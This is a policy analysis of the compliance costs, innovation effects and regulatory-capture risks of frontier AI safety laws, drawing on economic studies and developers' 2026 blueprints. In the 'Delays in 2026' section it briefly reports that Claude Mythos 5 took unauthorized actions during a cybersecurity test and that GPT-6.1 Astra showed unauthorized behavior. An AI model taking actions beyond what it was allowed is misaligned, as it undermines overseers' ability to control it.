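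These studies are good evidence against applying a complicated law with large fines to every company that uses AI. They are much weaker evidence against SB 53, because the app developers in Janßen's data would have no duties under it. Jia, Jin and Wagman warn that their results are difficult to generalize, even to other privacy laws. The investment results could still apply indirectly, because an investor in a small AI laboratory hopes it will become a large one and may care about the rules it would face by then.

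### What happens when small firms are exempt?

Many US regulations have lighter requirements for small companies, which seems to protect them. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, estimates the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory compliance work. It combines descriptions of what people do in each occupation with a survey covering about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Trebbi, Zhang and their co-author Michael Simkovic put the average at 1.3 to 3.3 percent of wages, depending on how broadly they define compliance.

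The share of the wage bill spent on compliance peaks at around 500 employees, where it is 47 percent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than in the largest. The share is therefore about a quarter higher in the largest firms than in the smallest, whereas the smallest would have the highest share if only fixed costs mattered. Trebbi and his colleagues attribute the pattern to lighter rules for small firms and to economies of scale in large ones, which can afford specialists, while middle-sized firms have neither advantage.

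Their measure does not separate the cost of setting up a compliance system, which may keep new firms from entering a market. It also omits companies that never opened. But the pattern probably applies to frontier AI, where the mid-sized firms would be developers with perhaps $600 million in revenue. They would have the same main duties as Google and far fewer people to carry them out.

An exemption can also discourage firms from growing. In France, a company with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this threshold to estimate what the duties cost. The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases, but France had too many firms just below 50 employees and too few above. They calculated from the size of this distortion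 that the rules worked like a 2.3 percent tax on labor and cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained because they paid lower wages and were exempt from the duties, while workers lost most.

These numbers may be far too high. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records instead of companies' tax returns, and the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared. Many firms had apparently grown past the threshold but reported fewer employees. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the *declared* number of employees passed 49. Garicano and colleagues had considered evasion and thought their results still held, but the payroll data is a serious problem for an estimate that depends on firms really staying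 small.

A frontier developer would have little reason to keep its annual revenue below $500 million. If crossing the threshold costs $2 million a year and the developer keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit, it needs $10 million in extra sales to cover the cost. Only a developer that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $510 million would profit from staying below the threshold. One that grows from $400 million to $800 million in a year skips that range. A stricter law that raised the cost to $20 million a year would widen the range to between $500 million and $600 million.

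Misreporting is the more realistic worry, because a company near 10²⁶ FLOP could choose a favorable way of counting its training compute. The French evidence suggests that a threshold becomes less effective as the measurement it relies on becomes less accurate.

### How much would the AI laws cost?

There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis lists costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. The EU's code of practice gives no figure either. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* quotes only the code's remark that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

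The closest thing to an official American figure comes from a proposed federal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would have made developers report on their most advanced models. The Commerce Department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, according to SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024). At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year for the whole industry. SIIA, a trade association, still objected that quarterly reporting would be a significant burden.

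Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI models to read the RAISE Act bill and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who opposed the bill, described the first-year burden as effectively one full-time employee, which is a tiny cost for a company that spends $100 million on training. The estimates may be too high for the law New York now has, because they were for a stricter version that included outside audits. But they are only guesses by AI models, and they leave out auditors' fees, computing power for tests and sales lost to delays.

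Fees on developers will also fund New York's new oversight office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. If the state divides the cost equally among developers, the fee is another fixed cost and weighs most on the smallest covered company. A fee proportional to revenue would avoid this.

Europe has more estimates, but most concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students, rather than frontier models. These estimates are also the most disputed. Mueller (2021), who worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent.

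The figure relied on a study by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, which quickly disowned the figure. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that its estimated 17 percent extra cost applied only to high-risk systems, and only for companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Mueller appears to have applied it to all AI investment. CEPS assumed that about 10 percent of systems were high-risk, which would reduce the total to roughly €3 billion. Even the 35 percent of the economy that Mueller's paper put in high-risk sectors would give only about €11 billion.

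Mueller defended his work in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), saying that he had included the cost of a quality management system, a set of formal procedures for checking a product. European Commission staff replied that most companies already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". Mueller's total for Europe was unreasonable, but his warning that a small business might pay up to €400,000 was reasonable for a company without a system. CEPS's own figures for a new one were €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

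Both sides had a stake in the estimates. CEPS did its study for the Commission, which had proposed the law. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, call Mueller's think tank a "high-profile US lobbyist". A more recent estimate of €3.3 billion a year, in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, comes from DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association that wants the EU to postpone the Act's deadlines. But who funded the estimates matters less here than the arithmetic, because anyone can check whether an estimate counts a cost for all systems when it applies only to some.

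Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost for one high-risk system at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. The estimates for single companies are easier to compare as shares of revenue. The New York row assumes $200 an hour, and the CEPS row includes a year's maintenance:

| Estimate | First-year cost | Share of 10 million in revenue | Share of 500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
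| New York's earlier bill (Rinehart) | $214,000–562,000 | 2.1–5.6% | 0.04–0.11% |
| EU quality management system (CEPS) | €264,000–401,000 | 2.6–4.0% | 0.05–0.08% |
| EU high-risk system (German statistical office) | about $600,000 | 6% | 0.12% |

The costs are similar, but they fall on different companies. A start-up with €10 million in revenue that sells software for grading students may have to pay the European costs but would owe nothing under New York's law. On this evidence, rules about how companies use AI are a bigger threat to small firms than rules for frontier developers.

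### Did New York's bill burden small developers?

IBM and Meta argued in 2025 that the RAISE Act would place unworkable burdens on small developers, according to PYMNTS's *As Congress Considers a Ban On State AI Regs* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it covered only the largest companies, which spent at least $100 million training frontier models.

Bores was right about who had duties under the bill. A company that can spend $100 million on training is small only compared with Google or Meta, and even Rinehart's highest first-year estimate is about 0.6 percent of that amount. The best support for the complaint was the clause on distilled models that cost as little as $5 million. This clause might well have worried a start-up, even though the $100 million test would have exempted it.

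The 2026 amendment dropped the spending test, so a small company can have duties under the act if it uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. This is a modest duty for a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on computing power.

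### How exempt firms could still be affected

**Contracts.** Large customers may ask small suppliers for assurances that no law requires. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* advises employers to ask AI vendors whether they comply with frameworks and incident reporting like those in SB 53. If 40 business customers each send a start-up an annual questionnaire that takes five hours to complete, it spends 200 hours a year on a law that does not apply to it. It could save most of that time by passing on the reports that its model's developer must already publish.

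Customers might also switch to larger suppliers, as websites did under the GDPR, but this pressure on small suppliers should be weaker under SB 53. European regulators could fine a website for its own use of tracking technology, which gave it a strong reason to drop an unfamiliar vendor. SB 53 penalizes frontier developers, not their customers.

**More expensive or more limited access.** A covered developer can pass its costs on to customers. If the $20 billion firm in the first example recovered its whole $102 million this way, its prices would rise by about 0.5 percent, and a start-up that spends $1 million a year on access to the model would pay about $5,000 more. Safeguards could hurt the start-up more than higher prices would. A biology start-up gets little value from a model whose filters block harmless questions, and if access depends on verification, a new company may have more trouble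 proving it is legitimate than a famous university would. The state laws do not require such filters, and developers have introduced them on their own, but a strict performance rule could make them mandatory.

Safety rules could hurt small firms indirectly if they lead to fewer open-weight models, because many small firms build on models they can download and run themselves. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that federal reporting duties could discourage open-source projects, whose contributors often work informally and in several countries. This describes many software projects, but it is less true of training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars, which need a well-funded organization behind them.

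SB 53 and the similar state laws allow developers to publish weights, so the extra paperwork alone is unlikely to stop many releases. But a rule that forbade release whenever someone could remove a dangerous model's safeguards would in effect ban open-weight versions of such models. Suppose a start-up runs an open-weight model for $300,000 a year and would pay $1 million a year for a closed one of the same quality. Losing the open model would cost it $700,000 a year, more than any of the compliance estimates above. The loss would be smaller if it could use an older open-weight model or a foreign one. This is probably the most serious way a frontier law could harm small firms, but the harm depends on how strict the law is and which models it blocks.

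**Duties for changing a model.** A start-up may also take a large model and train it further. SB 53 exempts the start-up if the changes are small. If lawmakers closed this gap by treating every such company as a frontier developer, a start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a model to legal documents could face the full $2 million fixed cost, forty times what the adaptation cost. A narrower rule would require the start-up only to rerun a standard set of safety tests and confirm that the model still refuses dangerous requests. If the original developer had to supply the tests and they cost $5,000 to run, the start-up would pay a tenth of what it spent on the adaptation.

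## Do safety rules slow research and innovation?

Strict safety rules can slow innovation, as US drug law probably did after 1962, but the frontier AI laws have had no visible effect of this kind yet. Developers delayed several models in 2026 for safety reasons, mostly because of their own requirements. It is hard to predict what a stricter law would add, partly because people use "slowing innovation" to mean at least four different things.

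### Four kinds of slowdown

| Effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Later releases | A planned release date, the actual date, and evidence that a safety requirement caused the gap |
| Fewer projects started | A drop in new projects among covered developers, but not among similar ones outside the law |
| Less open publication | Papers or model weights that developers withhold for legal reasons, not commercial ones |
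| Effort moved to safety work | Staff and computing power shifted to safety, and a record of what they were doing before |

Safety rules can delay the release of a model without slowing research. If a developer has to test a finished model for two months, customers get it later, but the developer's own researchers may be able to use it in the meantime. A law that makes developers publish their test results might delay releases while making research more open.

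Moving effort to safety research slows capability research only if the effort is taken from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the example of a developer that spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. If the developer doubles the safety share to 10 percent by taking computing power from capability research, that research loses a tenth of its computing power. If the extra 5 percent comes from the customers' share instead, customers lose a ninth of their service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before.

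### Evidence from drugs, pollution and aircraft

The best-known evidence that safety rules suppress innovation comes from medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the US, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended the rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time.

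In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 US drug amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He used earlier market data to predict how many they would have introduced without the law, and attributed nearly all of the decline to it. He estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs.

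Later research suggests the law was only part of the cause. The number of new drugs was already falling before 1962. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the US with Britain, where the rules were looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other causes tripled it. Federal reviewers later judged roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 older products ineffective, which casts doubt on Peltzman's view that the law had kept few useless drugs off the market.

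The delay also depends on how well the government funds the regulator. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and later reforms took effect. This is a good argument for giving an AI regulator enough staff. However, FDA review comes after years of clinical trials, so speeding it up removes only part of the delay.

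The main evidence that rules can encourage innovation comes from environmental regulation. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that strict but flexible pollution rules can push companies into innovations that partly or fully offset the cost of compliance. Economists usually test this as two claims. The weaker is that regulation leads to more innovation of some kind, and the stronger is that it leaves companies better off.

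The weaker claim has fairly good support. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that US industries with rising pollution-control costs later spent more on research but did not clearly produce more patents. A later review, which Abiri cites, concluded that regulation can encourage cleaner technology and generally has small effects on competitiveness. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that rules usually pay for themselves.

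By analogy, a strict AI law would probably lead to better monitoring and testing tools. These would be real innovations, but a company waiting for a more capable model might not see them that way. Pollution rules also have an advantage that AI rules lack, because a regulator can measure a factory's emissions and let the factory decide how to reduce them.

Aviation shows how safety rules can both help and distort an industry. In the 1920s, American aviation companies asked for federal safety rules because they thought the public would not trust flying without them. Today, the Federal Aviation Administration says, a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years to certify. That gives manufacturers a reason to keep modifying old designs. Boeing's 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people, was an update of a 1960s aircraft, and Boeing designed it so that pilots would need little new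 training.

An AI law could create a similar incentive if it required a long review for a new model and almost none for changes to an approved one. Developers might keep altering an old model when a new one would be safer. Regulators also understand aircraft much better than they understand AI. OpenAI wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But it acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

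### What testing and security cost

Estimates in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) put the cost of a frontier training program at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and projections for late 2027 reach $1 billion to $3 billion per model. No developer seems to have published its testing costs, but rough calculations suggest they are small by comparison.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of AI help for novices had 153 participants. If such a trial cost $20,000 per person, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about $3 million, or 0.6 percent of the cost of a $500 million training program. Rinehart's highest estimate for complying with New York's earlier bill is about 0.1 percent of that program's cost. These shares would fall if training kept getting more expensive.

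Security and monitoring are more expensive because their cost grows with the amount of computing they protect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model, which developers do throughout reinforcement learning as the model attempts tasks. If $150 million of the $500 million went to monitored inference, monitoring would cost another $30 million, ten times as much as the laboratory trial.

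OpenAI also wrote that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure and has an interest in appearing careful, but it described substantial disruption. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so capability research was probably delayed more.

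Delaying a model's release for safety tests may cost a developer more than the tests themselves. If the model would earn $100 million a month, a two-month delay means $200 million in revenue doesn't arrive on time. The developer may earn some of it later and lose the rest to rivals. A common standard would reduce the amount lost to rivals, because those with similar models would have to wait too.

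### Delays in 2026

OpenAI said in November that demanding stronger safety evidence slows its model releases but gives it more confidence to proceed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

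Anthropic also had delays. Nolan (2026) reported in September that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Governments have also caused some delays. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. Abiri recounts that a mandatory security assessment in China delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023.

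| Delayed work | Length of delay | Who required it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE Bot, 2023 | About six months | Chinese regulators, under a binding rule |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Staggered release | US officials, by request |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Anthropic, after two incidents |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | Still on hold in mid-August | OpenAI, after an incident and new signs of hacking ability |
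| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Shelved | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

Only Baidu's delay came from a binding rule on releases. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later passed the assessment within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit. If so, the first models under a new law may face much longer delays than later ones.

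Delaying the training of one model also does not delay AI progress by the same amount. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

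The same model predicts larger effects from a rule that makes developers wait before using a new model in AI research. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months.

Lifland thinks the figure of two or three days is slightly too low, and all these estimates are very uncertain. They also come from the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown and so has some reason to call Anthropic's delay small. But it seems right that a pause in one activity matters little if researchers can spend the time on another. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished training some models and would have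 spent the next few weeks refining them anyway, though outsiders can't easily check this.

### Have the laws slowed anyone down?

There was no visible slowdown after the EU duties began in August 2025 or after California's law took effect in January 2026. Developers kept releasing frontier models throughout 2026, and the delays mostly followed security incidents or unexpected jumps in hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, so its later delays can't simply be attributed to the laws.

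But the laws could have had an unnoticed effect, because there is no clean comparison group. California's law covers all the leading US developers, and the EU rules apply to any developer that offers its models in Europe. Britain had no rules on frontier development when *From Turing to Tomorrow* appeared in 2025, but its best-known developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to a company that California regulates. Chinese developers have rules of their own. Comparing the same developer before and after a law is not much better, since its chips, algorithms and public reputation also changed.

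Comparing release dates for the same model in different places would be a better test. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023, but not to the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions. If frontier models now regularly reached Europe two months late, European rules would be a likely cause, although researchers would have to separate the effects of the AI Act from those of privacy law. This test would measure only delays, so it would miss projects that nobody started.

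### Academic research

Universities have almost no direct duties under these laws because only a few large companies train models at the covered scale. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU's AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research.

The indirect effects could be larger. Academics depend on what frontier developers choose to share, and strict safeguards may block harmless questions in fields such as biology. Fear of lawsuits could also make companies publish less about their methods. But companies had commercial reasons for secrecy before any of these laws existed. OpenAI left GPT-4's size and training methods out of its 2023 technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. California's law may even help academics,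 since it requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

### Open-weight models and liability

Open-weight developers have more to fear from liability for later misuse than from paperwork. A company that runs its own model can watch for attacks and cut off a user, but it can't do either once it publishes the weights.

Suppose publishing a model's weights is worth $50 million to the developer and $500 million in total to the people who use them for free. There is a 1 percent chance that someone will use the model to cause $10 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $100 million. Society gains on average if the developer publishes. But a developer that had to pay for all later misuse would lose $50 million on average, so it would keep the weights private.

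With no liability, the developer would still publish if the chance of an attack were 10 percent and the expected damage $1 billion, which would be a bad decision for society. A negligence rule could avoid both mistakes by making the developer pay only if it had skipped reasonable tests or published despite an unreasonable risk. But the developer would need to know in advance what a court would consider reasonable, and there is little agreement about that for open-weight models.

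Small aircraft offer a rough precedent, because they also stay in use for decades after the manufacturer loses control of them. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed the decline on lawsuits over old planes. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed making small piston-engine planes. Recessions and other costs had also hurt sales, so liability explains only part of the decline, but it seems to have affected what companies were willing to build.

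The current AI laws are much milder. The three state laws allow open release and do not hold a developer liable for everything other people do with its model. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Even so, uncertainty about regulation can keep a model out of a market. In 2024 Meta denied EU users access to open-weight models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation, although its main concern was privacy law.

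### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks people greatly exaggerate how much safety rules slow AI development. His paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the belief that a country must give up oversight to win the AI race. Part of that belief is that oversight seriously slows development, because compliance takes money from research, reviews delay products, and talent and investment move elsewhere.

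Abiri argues that the design of a rule matters far more than whether there is one. He discusses drug reviews and pollution rules, but his main example is the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which companies try out new products under supervision. The sandbox cut authorization time by 40 percent, and participating companies raised 15 percent more money. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weak technology sector mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. He accepts that bad rules are expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

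This convincingly answers the claim that all oversight cripples innovation, but several of his examples can't support a stronger conclusion. The sandbox was faster than the regulator's normal process, which shows that one kind of regulation can be better than another but not that regulation is faster than none. His evidence that investors want clear rules is a survey about digital assets, though he presents it as early data on AI regulation. He also credits California's electric vehicle mandate with producing Tesla, but that mandate rewarded companies for selling a new product, while a frontier safety law would mostly require them to check one.

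Critics can add that lawmakers don't always choose well-designed rules and may not know what a rule will cost. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". For a California rule on risk assessments, two AI models predicted 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. These are chatbots' guesses about a different kind of law, but Dodd-Frank shows that regulation can impose large costs.

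The best answer to Abiri comes from the race argument. In Gan's model, a common rule reduces the danger mainly by making every developer go slower. Supporters can't promise both that a law will slow a dangerous race and that it won't slow developers. A disclosure rule may cause almost no delay, but a rule that can block a release will sometimes hold up a useful product, and its supporters need to argue that the extra safety is worth the wait.

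A lack of safety rules can also cause delays. After a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI suddenly stopped many research jobs and had to decide one by one which could resume. If a law had already required stronger isolation and monitoring, OpenAI would have paid for them earlier but might have avoided some of the disruption.

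## Do large developers support regulation to keep rivals out?

Large developers could profit from some of the rules they propose. But the 2026 blueprints from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly cover the few developers of the most capable models, so they would do little to shut out small companies. The more realistic worries are that the rules could slow a challenger just as it begins to compete with the leaders, and that the leaders could gain too much influence over what the rules require.

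### How a company can profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. A government can keep competitors out of a market, which a company can rarely do alone. The companies that gain have enough at stake to organize for such rules, while each customer loses too little to fight them. For example, the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks competed less with railroads.

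Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain even from a rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its rivals more. Suppose a safety rule costs a large developer $1 a month per subscriber and its smaller rivals $5. If the rivals raise their prices by $3, the large developer can charge its own customers $3 more without losing them to the rivals. After paying the $1, it makes $2 more per subscriber than before.

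Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why such rules often have respectable supporters. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because legal sellers had to close for the day. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, casting sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from competition as the bootleggers. The comparison explains how a coalition forms, but it doesn't show that the safety advocates are wrong.

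### Would an industry set its standard too high?

*Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Hayne Leland, 1979) models a market where buyers can't judge individual sellers, so every seller gets the same price, which reflects average quality. The best sellers leave because that price is too low for them. A minimum standard can help by removing the worst sellers. But Leland found that an industry that sets its own minimum may set it too low, and is more likely to set it too high, because having fewer sellers raises prices and benefits those who remain.

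Catastrophic risk changes this result, because in Leland's model poor quality hurts only the buyer. Most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer, so neither the developer nor its customers have enough reason to pay for prevention. An industry that wrote its own AI standard might therefore require too much of the paperwork that large companies handle easily and too little protection against catastrophes.

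Uri Ronnen reached a more favorable result in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991). In his model, two firms choose their quality and then their prices. Without a standard, they choose very different levels of quality, because firms with similar products compete harder on price. A minimum standard forces the low-quality firm to improve. The high-quality firm improves too, but the gap shrinks, so they compete harder on price. With a well-chosen standard, all buyers are better off and the high-quality firm makes less money. If frontier AI worked this way, a developer known for safety would be acting against its financial interest by supporting a common standard.

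Ronnen's result has limits. A standard strict enough to drive out the weaker firm would leave a monopoly. Tommaso Valletti also showed in 2000 that even a mild standard reduces overall welfare if the firms compete by choosing how much to sell instead of what to charge. That may sometimes describe frontier developers, since a shortage of chips can limit how many customers they serve.

### The accusation against Anthropic

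On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

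Anthropic was an obvious target because it was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, California's disclosure law. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that as the dispute spread, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make AI law for the whole country. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had a stake in it.

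A week after the accusation, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

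The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 hurts ordinary start-ups, although small frontier developers still have some basic duties. The point about customers is weaker, because a start-up that builds a product on Claude is not Anthropic's rival. A company trying to capture regulation would want many such customers and few start-ups that train competing models.

Amodei also told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it, but Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the accusation is that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models.

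### Four signs of a captured rule

Capture theory becomes testable if it predicts what a captured rule would contain. Such a rule should do at least some of the following:

- cost newcomers more than established companies
- require what established companies already do
- give those companies control over the standard
- replace stricter laws

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Covers the most capable models, with no numerical threshold | Covers only developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Initially covers every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its revenue |
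| Existing practice | Starts from three state laws and adds a federal evaluation | Adds regular risk reports, which Anthropic already publishes, and outside reviews | Relies on frameworks that most leading developers already have, and audits against them |
| Control | A government center that develops tests with the companies | A government agency and independent evaluators | An industry-funded body with industry seats on its board |
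| Stricter laws | Overrides state laws on frontier risks | Overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal | Gives the federal government the lead, with no explicit override |

The Google column comes from Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026).

### A toll for challengers

All three blueprints exempt small companies for now, but a challenger would lose that protection once it grew too large to qualify. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) predicts that start-ups and open-source developers would find a complicated certification process much harder than the leading companies would.

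Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up enters the frontier tier. OpenAI promises not to lock today's industry structure into law. Khan replies that whether this promise holds depends on where the threshold is and who pays for compliance, and OpenAI specifies neither.

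Delays could be a bigger problem for newcomers than fees. Suppose an evaluator needs three months to examine a company for the first time and three weeks for one it knows well. A newcomer with a single product would then wait about ten weeks longer than Google for its evaluation to finish, with nothing to sell in the meantime. A government could reduce this disadvantage by paying for a newcomer's first evaluation and letting the evaluation start early.

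Google's plan would be hardest on a challenger with no revenue, since any company with a frontier model would have to join the new body, and Google doesn't explain how members would divide the cost. Anthropic's proposed fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so they would hurt Google much more than a challenger, which is the opposite of what capture theory predicts.

OpenAI would also forbid federal agencies to use frontier systems that have not passed a recognized safety evaluation. If the government missed its deadline for an evaluation, the developer could still release the model to the public but apparently couldn't sell it to those agencies. This would favor whichever companies the evaluators examined first.

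Anthropic wants developers to report unauthorized distillation of their models to the government and to each other. The security concern is real, because a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards. But distillation is also a cheap way for rivals to catch up. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that when the Chinese company Moonshot nearly matched the best American models in July, many people suspected it had used distillation.

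### Duties the leaders already meet

Google's and Anthropic's proposals both build on what the leading companies already do. Google says most frontier developers already have the kind of framework it wants to require. State law already requires many of the disclosures Anthropic proposes, as Amodei points out. Anthropic's main additions are regular risk reports and outside reviews. It already has some experience with both, so they would probably cost it less than they would cost OpenAI or Google.

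This fits Salop and Scheffman's theory, except that the rivals whose costs would rise are other large developers. The evidence would look the same if Anthropic had adopted these practices because it thought they were right and then wanted everyone to follow them. There is also a good reason to make existing practice compulsory. Anthropic argues that SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies, and several had already weakened theirs.

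Anthropic has proposed giving the government power to block models, which is harder to explain as self-protection because the government could block Anthropic's own models. A company with a lead might benefit if every developer had to slow down, but Anthropic would also risk an agency blocking its model and approving a rival's.

State laws suggest that the companies' influence has mostly weakened rules. CSIS found that modest measures that mirror industry practice became law, while the most demanding bills failed. Industry pressure wasn't the only reason, but the pattern fits companies trying to avoid burdens better than it fits companies seeking strict rules to exclude competitors.

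### Who would write the standard?

Google's proposal gives companies the most control. The frontier AI regulatory organization it proposes would have independent directors and industry representatives on its board, and could base rules on guidelines from the industry's Frontier Model Forum. A company could correct problems before an auditor finished the report, which would stay confidential. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), by Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary.

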